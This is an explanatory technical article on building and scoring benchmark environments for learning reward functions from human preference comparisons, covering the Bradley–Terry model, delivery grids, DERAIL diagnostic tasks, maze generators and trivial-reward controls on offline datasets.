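# Designing benchmark environments for evaluating reward learning from human preferences

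## Learning a reward from comparisons, and how it is tested

Preference-based reward learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, for a task whose goal nobody has written as a formula. A person says which of two short stretches of the agent's behaviour is better. An algorithm uses many such judgements to infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the agent does. The agent then trains until its behaviour earns a high total reward. The best-known application is fine-tuning large language models, but much of the research on the method itself uses grids, mazes, video games and simulated robots.

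In a small artificial world, unlike in real life, the designer can write the right reward function, hide it from the learning algorithm, and then measure how well the algorithm did without it. A benchmark environment is a world built for this purpose, together with its task, labels and scoring rule. The reward function the designer wrote is called the true reward, and the one the algorithm infers is called the learned reward.

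### A grid with a van in it

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery task that illustrates the basic terms. A van drives on a grid of ten by ten cells. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moving one cell up, down, left or right. Each move onto white road gives a reward of −1, and each move onto brick gives −2. A coin in a cell adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination gives 50 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Hitting a sheep gives −50 and also ends the episode. Together, these rules are the reward function, which assigns a number to every move.

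The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. A van that crosses three cells of plain white road and reaches the destination on its fourth move has a return of 47, and the same trip over brick has a return of 44. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each possible move in each state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state.

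Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, the distribution of starting states, and the reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the van got there. Many tasks also have a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the later it comes, but the delivery task doesn't use one.

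Without the price list, the van can still drive and the learning algorithm can still record where it goes, but the algorithm has to learn from the comparisons that the destination and a sheep differ in value.

### From a comparison to a reward

A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A comparison is a pair of segments with a label that marks which one is preferred, or that neither is. In the experiments that made the method popular, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently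 than to score them consistently.

To turn labels into a reward function, the algorithm needs a preference model: a formula for the probability that a teacher prefers one segment to another, given some candidate reward. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Add up the candidate's rewards within each segment to get its partial return, and write R(A) and R(B) for the two sums. Then

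P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Chess ratings use the same idea, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose a candidate reward gives segment A a partial return of +1 and segment B a partial return of −2. The gap is 3, so the probability that the teacher prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95. If the partial returns were equal, it would be 0.5.

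Fitting the reward means searching for the candidate reward function that makes the actual labels most probable. The cross-entropy loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual label. If the teacher preferred A, the loss on this pair is 0.05. If the teacher preferred B, the loss is 3.05, and the fitting procedure will shift the candidate's rewards to narrow or reverse the gap between the partial returns. If the label is "equally good", the loss is the average of the two, 1.55, compared with a minimum of 0.69 when the partial returns are equal. The algorithm sums these losses over all comparisons and adjusts the reward function, typically a neural network, to reduce the total.

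The formula depends only on the gap between partial returns, so adding the same constant to every step's reward changes nothing when the segments are equally long. Partial returns of 0 and −3, for example, also give a probability of 0.95. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them. Multiplying all rewards by a constant does change the probability; doubling them in the example widens the gap to 6 and raises the probability to 0.998. The scale of the reward therefore also determines how often the teacher errs in this model. Christiano and colleagues thought that the formula understated error in easy cases, since people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer, so they assumed that one answer in ten was random. That would lower the 0.95 to 0.91.

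A label also applies to a whole segment. A single comparison doesn't show which steps in a segment deserved the credit, so the algorithm can infer this only by fitting many segments in which the same kinds of step appear alongside different ones.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as widely used but notes that it may not match how people actually judge. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) calls the model limiting but still uses it in experiments with simulated labels. The main alternative keeps the same formula but replaces partial return with regret, the expected return that a segment's actions lose compared with optimal ones.

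### The training loop

Where do the segments come from? Christiano and colleagues took them from the agent's own behaviour while it was learning, and their procedure is still the standard one. It has three parts, which run at the same time and feed one another:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the current reward network predicts.
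2. The system selects pairs of segments from this behaviour and sends them to a person for comparison.
3. The reward network is refitted to all the comparisons collected so far, and its new predictions go back to the first part.

The first segments come from an untrained policy acting at random. The system then trains several reward networks on different resamplings of the labels, draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and keeps the pairs on which the networks disagree most. With this procedure, 700 human comparisons were enough for simulated robots to learn tasks such as running and hopping, while Atari games took 5,500. In both cases, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

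When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the early segments never included, where the reward network's predictions are little better than guesses.

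The loop has a weakness because the policy determines which questions get asked. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in *DERAIL*, a suite of very small diagnostic tasks. When the agent first reaches an excellent state, the reward network has no data there, so its prediction is arbitrary and will probably be lower than its prediction for some familiar, mediocre state. Training then steers the agent away from the excellent state, and the error persists because the teacher sees no more segments from it. In one task, where the agent must make ten correct choices in a row before it earns any reward, the 2017 method did worse than algorithms that learned from demonstrations.

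Newer work changes the components of the training loop more than its structure. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes training a simulated robot arm with labels from a vision-language model instead of a person, but the training still alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

### The basic test

To test such a method, the designer first writes a true reward. A simulated teacher, a program with access to that reward, labels pairs of segments. The learning algorithm receives only the segments and the labels. It fits a learned reward, and an optimiser finds a policy that does well under it. Finally, the designer runs this policy and adds up the true reward it receives.

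Knox and colleagues ran the test on 100 randomly generated delivery maps. Each segment began in a random cell and continued for three random moves. The simulated teacher labelled pairs of segments using the true reward function, and the algorithm estimated a reward function from the labels. Value iteration, a standard method for finding an approximately optimal policy in a world this small, then used the estimate to produce the policy to be scored. The researchers counted the maps on which that policy earned close to the best possible return.

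Christiano and colleagues had used the same design on a larger scale. Their simulated teacher always picked the segment with the higher true reward, and they compared the resulting agents with agents trained directly on the true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained from 700 labels performed nearly as well as those trained directly. The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained from 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to direct training on Pong and BeamRider, but on Breakout and Space Invaders they improved substantially without catching up.

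Simulated teachers are convenient because they answer instantly, but *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning, gives a more basic reason for using them. Researchers can't access the reward function in a human teacher's head, so they can't score the final policy against it. With a simulated teacher, they can use the same reward function to generate the labels and score the policy.

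### Normalised return

A raw return is hard to read. Whether 20 is a good score in the delivery task depends on how much a van could earn on that map and how much it would earn by driving at random. Benchmarks therefore rescale it, and the common form is

normalised return = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (optimal return − random policy's return),

with every return measured under the true reward. Random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. Freire and colleagues use these two reference points. So do Knox and colleagues in their description, with anything above 0.9 counting as near-optimal, although the formula printed in their paper divides by the optimal return alone and gives optimal play exactly 1 only if random driving earns nothing.

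In most video games and robot simulations, nobody knows the optimal return. Lee and colleagues instead divide by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, and they leave out the random policy. Suppose that on one map random driving earns −40, optimal driving earns 40, an agent trained on the true reward earns 30, and the policy under test earns 20. The policy's normalised return is 0.75 when scaled between the random and optimal returns, and 0.67 by Lee and colleagues' method. Their score can also exceed 1, because the reference agent is imperfect. In the 2017 experiments, robots trained with 1,400 labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. A plain ratio is also misleading when returns are negative. An agent that earns −10 where the reference agent earns −20 has done better but would score 0.5.

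Even a single paper commonly uses more than one measure. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports normalised scores for walking robots and mazes, and the percentage of successful attempts for robot arms. Readers can learn little by comparing a 0.9 on one benchmark with a 0.9 on another until they know what 0 and 1 stand for on each.

### Reward failure and optimiser failure

For years, researchers ran these tests on suites built for ordinary reinforcement learning, as Freire and colleagues recount. In such a suite, every algorithm receives the same reward, so the scores compare optimisers. When the reward is also learned, the score depends on both reward learning and optimisation, and either can fail. In a reward failure, the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour. In an optimiser failure, the learned reward is sound, but the training algorithm does not find a policy that does well under it. Gleave,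 Dennis and colleagues (2020) showed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a reward by the policy trained on it can make the reward seem better or worse than it is.

An agent can earn a perfect score with a wrong learned reward if the test doesn't expose the error. In their example, an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The algorithm learns that A is best but ranks C above B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes there and scores perfectly. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. The delivery grid offers a milder case. If the learned reward assigns brick the same value as white road, the van will still take the right route on any map where the only shortest route is plain white road, and the score won't reveal the mistake.

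*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in a simulated robot arm told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images against an instruction. Training on it raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from a starting level of 17.2%, which would count in Robometer's favour on an ordinary benchmark. But the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points. When the same optimiser trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. Only the reward differed, so Robometer's reward caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures. A direct check of Robometer's accuracy would also have missed this, because it scored a random success above a random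 failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

A good reward can also lead to a low score. In the Atari driving game Enduro, the agent earns points by overtaking, but an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes anything. Christiano and colleagues found that their optimiser struggled both with the true reward and with simulated labels that followed it faithfully. Human labels worked better than either, because people tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. The labels that departed from the game's scoring therefore produced the higher score, which is a problem for using that score to measure how faithful the learned reward is.

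*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? (2025)* proves a related result for language models. If a reward model gives nearly the same reward to everything the starting policy tends to produce, training is slow no matter how accurate the reward model is. A more accurate reward model is therefore not always better to train on.

The usual safeguard, which Luo and colleagues used, is to train the same optimiser on the true reward with the same budget. If that agent also fails, a low score for the learned reward is weak evidence against the reward. If it succeeds where the agent trained on the learned reward fails, the problem is probably in the learned reward, though that reward may rank behaviour correctly and just be hard to optimise. Small grids largely avoid this difficulty because value iteration is unlikely to fail on them, which is a strong reason to include at least one in any benchmark.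 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated tasks, including insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions, where training policies took too much compute. They instead checked whether the learned and true rewards ranked 500 recorded trajectories in the same order.

By the end of training, the policy has learned from a long succession of reward networks, each fitted to more labels than the last, and its score reflects all of them. Researchers test separately whether an agent can learn the task from the final network alone, by freezing that network and training a new agent on it from scratch.

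## Building the grid, maze or control task

The test environment can make a reward-learning method look good or bad. Freire and colleagues note that any Markov decision process could in principle serve as a test, and propose three criteria for narrowing the choice: isolation, parsimony and coverage.

Isolation means that each task tests one thing, either an ability such as coping with noise or the absence of a known fault, so that a low score points to a cause. Parsimony means that the task is as simple as that purpose allows. Simple tasks suit more algorithms and run fast enough to repeat many times, which averages out luck. Coverage, in their usage, is a property of the whole suite, whose tasks should together exercise many different abilities. (Elsewhere in reward learning, coverage usually means how much of the space of possible situations the compared segments include.)

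Freire and colleagues compare such tasks to software unit tests, which each check one small part of a program. Unit tests are less realistic than a test of the whole program, but they run quickly, and a failure shows the programmer where to look.

### The DERAIL tasks

The suite covers methods that learn from demonstrations and methods that learn from comparisons. Most of its tasks have adjustable difficulty settings, and the table lists the defaults.

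| Task | World | Fault or ability it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Four states. A safe route reaches the goal, worth 1, in two moves. A shortcut takes one move but has an even chance of ending in a state worth −100. | Mistaking a lucky outcome for a good choice |
| NoisyObs | A 5×5 grid. The agent starts in a corner and earns 1 for each step it spends at the centre. It observes its two coordinates and 20 random numbers. | Fitting the reward to noise |
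| Branching | A path with ten junctions and two choices at each. A wrong turn leads to a dead end, and only the end of the path pays. | Too little exploration |
| Parabola | The agent moves right by 0.05 a step for 20 steps and adjusts its height to follow a random parabola. Its penalty is the squared error. | Difficulty with continuous actions |
| LargestSum | A single decision. The agent sees 50 random numbers and picks the half with the larger sum. | Difficulty with many inputs |
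| InitShift | A tree with two levels of choices. The demonstrator starts at the root, and the learner starts one level down, on the left branch. | Dependence on demonstrations from a different starting point |
| ProcGoal | A large grid. The agent starts up to 100 moves from the middle, with a goal ten moves away, and each step costs the remaining distance. | Failure to generalise to unseen positions |
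| Sort | The agent has eight swaps to put four random numbers in order. | Failure to learn a rule that compares inputs |

A further pair of tasks, EarlyTerm, checks for a bias towards ending or prolonging episodes.

RiskyPath tests for a known flaw in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations. The method assumes that a demonstrator can choose to follow any high-reward trajectory. Since the risky shortcut sometimes reaches the goal sooner, the method can infer a reward that favours taking it. It scored poorly in the experiments, as predicted, while a later version that handles chance correctly did well. Learning from comparisons carries a similar risk, because a segment in which the shortcut succeeded can have a higher partial return than a segment from the safe route.

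In InitShift, the two leaves on the left branch are worth 1 and −1, and the two on the right are worth −1 and 2. The demonstrator always goes to the leaf worth 2, so its recordings contain nothing about the left branch, where the learner has to choose. The preference learner compares segments from its own side of the tree, and it was the only algorithm that succeeded. InitShift is therefore nearly a guaranteed pass in a benchmark of preference learning alone. Whether a task isolates a weakness depends on which algorithms the designer wants to distinguish.

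How hard the other tasks are depends on their settings. In Branching, an agent that chooses at random gets through all ten junctions about once in 1,024 episodes. Freire and colleagues gave each run 500,000 steps, enough for such an agent to succeed about fifty times. With 20 junctions, the rate would fall to about one episode in a million. Until the agent gets through all the junctions, every segment has a partial return of zero, so comparisons carry no information about the goal. ProcGoal has about 808,000 combinations of start and goal. A run has time for fewer than 17,000 episodes, so the agent encounters at most about 2% of these combinations.

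Even on a small task, an algorithm can fail for reasons the task wasn't designed to test. On Sort, even PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trained on the true reward, fell short of expert play in some runs. Freire and colleagues also tested two implementations of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on Parabola. One came close to expert level and the other did worse than random behaviour, so published rankings of algorithms may partly reflect differences in implementation.

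### Repairing an unstable preference learner

Freire and colleagues tested the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, using labels from the true reward. They repeated each test with 15 random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. Some runs reached expert level, while others did little better than random behaviour. Average performance on Branching was low.

Freire and colleagues attributed this to the weakness in the training loop described earlier, where the policy determines which questions get asked and can settle too early. An experiment with NoisyObs gave some support for this explanation. They enlarged the grid to 7×7 and varied the number of irrelevant random inputs from 5 to 500. The average return was higher with 50 noise inputs than with 5, even though more noise should make the task harder. Results varied widely between seeds with 5 inputs, and even the best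 runs were mediocre with 500. They conjectured that a moderate amount of noise kept the behaviour varied for longer, which gave the teacher more varied segments to compare.

They then tried three repairs:

- **Slower policy learning.** A lower learning rate keeps the policy close to random for longer.
- **Random actions in the queries.** When the system collects segments for comparison, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time.
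- **An exploration bonus.** The agent earns extra reward for situations that seldom appear in the comparisons.

Slower learning, random actions and the exploration bonus all raised the return on Branching, though slower learning helped only modestly. Random actions gave the most stable results, matching or clearly beating the original method's return on every task. The exploration bonus also helped on LargestSum but did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because the agent spent too long exploring their large state spaces.

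The success of random actions is the best evidence for the explanation, because this fix changes only the behaviour sent for comparison. The other two fixes also change how the policy learns, so their gains could have another cause. The bonus shows why it is useful to test each problem in a separate task. A single large task would have combined the bonus's benefit to exploration and the wandering it causes into one score.

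### The delivery grid

Knox and colleagues built the delivery grid for a different purpose. They wanted to learn what people's preferences depend on, so the grid had to suit human judges as well as algorithms. Besides the prices given earlier, it has a few rules that look minor but matter to the design.

Coins stay in place after the van drives over them. If they vanished, the state would have to include which coins were left, and each extra coin would double the number of states. The van can't accumulate positive reward by driving back and forth over a coin, because the coin's reward at most cancels the penalty for the road beneath it. If the van tries to move into a house or off the edge of the map, it stays where it is and still receives the penalty for the surface it is on. Each episode starts in a random cell, so a policy can't score well by covering only one route.

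Knox and colleagues wanted people to recognise bad behaviour easily, such as hitting a sheep, but to find it hard to work out optimal behaviour from most cells. For example, it is hard to tell whether a van should cross three cells of brick or take a longer way round past a coin. They considered this typical of many real tasks. It also made the test less favourable to their own theory that people judge segments by regret, which assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. A map with an obvious best route would have satisfied that assumption by design.

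### A hundred random variants

A result from one map may depend on a quirk of its layout, so Knox and colleagues wrote a generator and produced 100 variants for their tests with simulated labels. The generator picks a height of 5, 6 or 10 cells and a width of 3, 6, 10 or 15. It makes one cell the destination and 0, 10 or 30% of the cells failures, which end the episode. It also makes between 0 and 80% of the cells mildly bad and between 0 and 20% mildly good, and places them all at random.

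The rewards also vary. Reaching the destination adds 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50, a failure subtracts 5, 10 or 50, and a mildly bad cell subtracts 2, 5 or 10. (The paper's appendix swaps the values for destination and failure cells, evidently by mistake.) Mildly good cells always add 1, plain road always subtracts 1, and there is no brick.

Assigning rewards at random produces some worlds in which the van does better by not making the delivery. Suppose the destination is worth 1 and lies ten moves away over plain road, while a failure worth −5 lies two moves away. Making the delivery returns −8 and deliberately failing returns −6, so failing is the better choice. If two coins lie side by side on plain road, a van can shuttle between them for a return of 0, which also beats a distant destination worth 1. A simulated teacher can easily label such worlds, but people would probably find them baffling.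 On the map for human subjects, reaching the destination was the best option from every cell.

The odd variants are also useful because an algorithm that merely tends to end or prolong episodes will do well on some of the 100 grids and badly on others.

### What exact planning buys

In a world this small, the designer can calculate the best behaviour with value iteration instead of training an agent to find it. Every cell starts with a value of zero. Each sweep of the map updates every cell by adding the reward for each of the four moves to the value of the cell it leads to, and keeping the highest total. After one sweep, the cells next to the destination have a value of 50, and after two, their neighbours across plain road have a value of 49. The sweeps continue until the values stop changing. On the delivery map, each sweep covers at most 400 combinations of cell and move.

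Planning this way makes optimiser failure very unlikely. Two details of Knox and colleagues' procedure are worth copying. A bad learned reward can make the van drive forever, with a return of minus infinity, so they discounted later rewards slightly, by a factor of 0.999 per step. When several moves were equally good, their policy chose among them at random, so the score didn't depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

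Exact planning also gives the regret of any segment and the optimal return, which makes a normalised score of 1 meaningful. The designer can list every possible comparison. Knox and colleagues enumerated every three-move segment on the delivery map and paired them all, producing nearly 30 million pairs.

In a follow-up study, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) used such calculations to examine what happens when the teacher judges by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns a score for how each move compares with the best available one, and treats that score as a reward. They compared a van that took the highest-scoring move in each cell with one that planned ahead to maximize its total score.

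The two vans performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. The researchers predicted which van would do better by checking whether some loop on the map had a positive total score, which would keep the planning van circling forever, and whether truly optimal behaviour ended the episode. They were right in 73 of the 75 runs, but they had to know the best loop and the optimal behaviour on every map to make the prediction.

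### Continuous mazes and simulated robots

Few real tasks have only a hundred cells and four moves per cell. In a continuous maze, the agent's position and velocity can take any value, so a program cannot visit every state in turn. Designers often use a coarse, discrete copy of the maze instead. *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?* (2025), a study of learned simulators, uses a U-shaped maze on a five-by-five layout. Breadth-first search, which explores a map outward from the start one step at a time, finds the shortest route on the discrete copy, and the continuous agent follows that route.

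To create a deliberately worse policy, the study moves one wall, finds the shortest route through the altered maze, and runs that policy in the original maze, where it has to take a longer route. A preference benchmark could use the same method to produce two behaviours whose ranking is known in advance. But the shortest sequence of cells isn't necessarily the fastest path for an agent with momentum, so the "optimal" policy is only approximately optimal.

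The robot tasks in B-Pref are further removed from anything a designer can solve exactly. In the four that Lee and colleagues chose, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button and to sweep a puck into a hole. The reward network must handle continuous movement and physical contact, and assign rewards to situations that no earlier segment contained, so a method that works only with a short list of cell types will fail.

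Lee and colleagues deliberately left out two kinds of realism. The agents receive numerical readings of the robot's state instead of camera images, because learning to see is a separate problem. The true rewards are also dense, meaning that they change as the agent makes progress. With a sparse reward, given only on success, two early segments that both miss the goal have the same partial return, so comparing those returns doesn't show which segment came closer.

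Results are harder to interpret without an optimal return to compare them against. Lee and colleagues compared PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, with PEBBLE, a newer algorithm that did better on most tasks and had a particularly large lead on the robot arm. Both algorithms fit the reward with the same loss, and Lee and colleagues gave them the same pre-training and query selection method. The main remaining difference is the optimiser. PEBBLE relabels its old experience with the latest learned reward and reuses it, while PrefPPO learns only from fresh experience. On the robot arm, the score was also the raw success rate, not divided by a reference agent's result. Much of PEBBLE's lead could therefore reflect better optimisation of the learned reward instead of a better reward.

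Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, describe two widely used intermediate options, a toolkit for grids and one for simple three-dimensional rooms. The two have nearly the same programming interface, and a designer can build the same task in both. In their example, where an agent must go to an object of a named colour, the code that lays out the world took 26 lines in the grid version and 19 in the three-dimensional one. They argue that physics simulators are much harder to extend.

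However, results may not carry over from one version to the other. Starting the three-dimensional agent with parts of a network trained on the grid had effects ranging from a 4% improvement in learning to a 31% loss, depending on which parts were copied and whether they were frozen. In many of these worlds the agent also sees only its immediate surroundings, so it may be unable to reach the ceiling set by planning on the full map.

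### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A task can't show which method is better if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Knox and colleagues encountered both problems when they used 100 random grids to compare two ways of learning a reward, one based on regret and one on partial return, each with labels generated by its own formula. Given 3,000 comparisons, both methods were near-optimal on 88 grids. Only 11 grids separated them, 8 in favour of regret and 3 in favour of partial return.

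With ten comparisons, the two methods' results differed on 38 grids, the most at any dataset size tested. With three comparisons, at least one method was already near-optimal on 61 grids. Three comparisons give little information about a reward, so a wide range of rewards must lead to good behaviour on many of these grids. A designer who reported only the largest dataset would conclude that the choice of method hardly matters. The pass mark of 0.9 also hides some of the difference. A statistical test on the actual returns still favoured regret at 3,000 comparisons (p ≤ 0.001).

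Researchers often set a task's difficulty by intuition. *Extraction of human preferences*, a 2021 project, examined whether an agent trained in an environment with a human in it learns to represent that human's preferences in its internal state. The team trained one program to predict the preferences from the agent's internal state and another to predict them from data about the environment alone. If the environment data are enough to predict the preferences, the agent's internal state can't improve the prediction. Mislav, a member of the team, later wrote that the preference was too easy to learn in their gridworld and too hard in some other environments, with a "golden middle" in between. He said the team had mostly chosen preferences by intuition and adjusted them based on the results.

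A designer who keeps adjusting a task until a favoured method shows an advantage has partly built that advantage into the task. This is understandable in exploratory work but risky in a benchmark. It is safer to fix a range of difficulties in advance and publish the results for all of them, as Knox and colleagues did with seven dataset sizes.

The training budget also affects difficulty. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) tested behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy recorded actions, on unseen mazes. With the paper's standard training, the agent solved 2% of them. Ten times as much training raised this to 34%, and a larger network to 53%. The task would have looked nearly impossible for this method from the first result alone.

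### Mazes with computable answers

Labyrinth is one of several recent benchmarks that can generate as many layouts as the designer wants while keeping optimal behaviour computable. It stores each maze as a graph, with tiles as points and open passages as links, so a program can find the best move from any tile. It also checks that no layout appears twice, within or across the training and test sets. It sets rewards so that the shortest route always earns exactly 1, however long it is, which makes scores comparable between mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth for learning from demonstrations, but none of these features depends on demonstrations.

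Most of the other recent mazes test language models, vision models or ordinary reinforcement learning, but their generators solve problems that a designer of preference benchmarks will also face.

Randomly placed walls can cut the agent off from the goal, so some generators check that it can be reached. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes each cell of an 8×8 grid a wall with probability 0.2, then discards any layout with an open cell that the agent can't get to. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) adds walls one at a time and checks after each that a route remains. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns rewards from demonstrations, by contrast deliberately cuts every goal off from the start in every second maze. Such a maze can still be informative about a reward, because the agent's behaviour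 then depends entirely on how it values everything else.

Ties between routes can make scoring inaccurate. *From Pixels to BFS* counts an answer as correct only if it matches a listed shortest path, and it lists at most 50. An open 9×9 grid has 12,870 shortest paths between opposite corners, so the list could leave out correct answers in mazes with few walls. Scoring each route by its total true reward avoids this problem because equally good routes get equal scores.

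*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) removes ties. Its mazes have no loops, so exactly one path connects any two cells and every choice at a junction is either right or wrong. The designers control difficulty through the number of junctions on the correct path, the density of dead ends, and the total length of the false branches relative to the correct path. Such mazes would suit a test of exploration, but they would be a poor test of whether an algorithm has learned the relative reward of brick and white road, because a van with only one route never has to choose between them.

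Item prices matter only if the maze forces the agent to choose between items. The generator in *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a 9×9 grid with the start and exit in opposite corners, gold in a third corner and diamonds in the fourth. It removes extra walls to create several routes and sets the move limit to seven more than the longer of the two single-item routes. It rejects any maze in which the agent could collect both items within the limit. With no walls in the way, the trip through either corner takes 16 moves, so the limit is 23, while visiting both takes 32. In every maze that passes, the agent must choose between gold and diamonds, and its choice reveals which is worth more under its reward. Scattering items at random, as in the delivery variants, doesn't guarantee this trade-off.

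### Objections to toy worlds

An agent may score well in a small grid world by exploiting some regularity of the grid, without learning anything useful elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of small worlds, but realistic physics doesn't solve the problem. Gavenski and Rodrigues tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot often used in benchmarks. At each step they looked up the most similar state in an expert's recordings and repeated the expert's action. This earned 3,530 points, against the expert's 3,536. In MountainCar, a simpler task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, they replayed a single recorded sequence of actions in 100 new episodes without looking at the state. The average score was good enough to count as solving the task. Both tasks start from nearly the same state every time, so repeating recorded actions is enough to score well. Varied layouts protect against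 this better than realistic physics does, and they are easier to produce in a grid.

A second criticism, which is harder to answer, is that grids present the learner with ready-made objects. In the main delivery experiments, the algorithm receives a description of each move in terms of the features that determine its reward, and only has to find a weight for each feature. A real system must first form concepts such as "sheep" from raw data. Success on the grid therefore shows that an algorithm can find the right weights once it has the right concepts, but not that it can form those concepts. Experiments on robots with camera images would test this, but a low score could then mean that the system misread either the preferences or the images. These experiments would also cost more, so they would be repeated less often and fewer groups could run them.

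Small worlds may also leave out much of human inconsistency. People make mistakes, change their minds and disagree with one another. A grid can include mistakes: Knox and colleagues made optimal behaviour hard to identify partly for this reason, and Lee and colleagues program errors into their simulated teachers. But if people disagree about what is worth wanting, such as how large the penalty for hitting a sheep should be, there is no single true reward to score the result against, and the basic test can't be run. A larger or more realistic world would have the same problem, because the test would still need one true reward.

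## Checking that the task cannot be solved without a good reward

In the basic test, an agent can sometimes score as high with an uninformative reward as with a learned one, because the recorded data, the optimiser or the rule for ending episodes already favours the right behaviour. To check for this, the designer replaces the learned reward with a trivial one, such as zero everywhere, trains an agent on it with the same optimiser and budget, and scores the result under the true reward. If the score hardly falls, a high score on that task is not evidence that the algorithm learned a good reward.

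Even the delivery grid can fail this check. Some of the random maps that Knox and colleagues generated have no failure cells, so an episode can end only at the destination. If the reward is −1 for every move, whatever the van drives over, a planner will take the shortest route to the destination to end the episode as soon as possible. It will miss only the detours that would have raised the true return. If the reward is zero on the same map, every move is equally good, so the van picks moves at random and its normalised return is 0. A designer who tried only the zero reward would wrongly conclude that the map was sound, so the control needs several trivial rewards, including constants of both signs.

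### The control on seventeen datasets

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this control on D4RL, a popular collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. In offline preference learning, the compared segments also come from this dataset, and the optimiser trains on the recordings with each step labelled with the learned reward.

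For the control, Shin and colleagues left out the preferences. They trained agents on each dataset with its true rewards, then with every reward set to zero, and then with every reward set to the dataset's average. They tried four offline algorithms and tabulated the results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three random seeds. They summarised each dataset with a degradation percentage:

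degradation = max(T − best, 0) / (T − worst) × 100%.

T is the score with the true reward. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest scores among three baselines: the constant reward, the zero reward and a policy that acts at random. The table shows six of the 17 datasets.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
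| Flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

In Maze2D-Umaze, the agent pushes a ball to a fixed goal. The best baseline falls short of the true reward by 104.4 − 56.5 = 47.9 points, and the worst by 104.4 − 49.5 = 54.9. Dividing the first gap by the second shows that about 87% of what the agent gains over random behaviour depends on the reward. Hopper-medium contains recordings of the one-legged Hopper robot at a medium level of skill. There the constant reward scored 1,192.8 and the true reward 1,152.1. Because T − best is negative, the formula replaces it with zero and the dataset fails.

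When the random policy is the worst baseline, the degradation is 1 minus the normalised return of the best trivial reward. A normalised return of 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward. A constant reward has a normalised return of 0.13 on Maze2D-Umaze and 0.97 on Halfcheetah-medium, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run. A new method that scored 0.97 on Halfcheetah-medium would therefore do no better than a constant reward.

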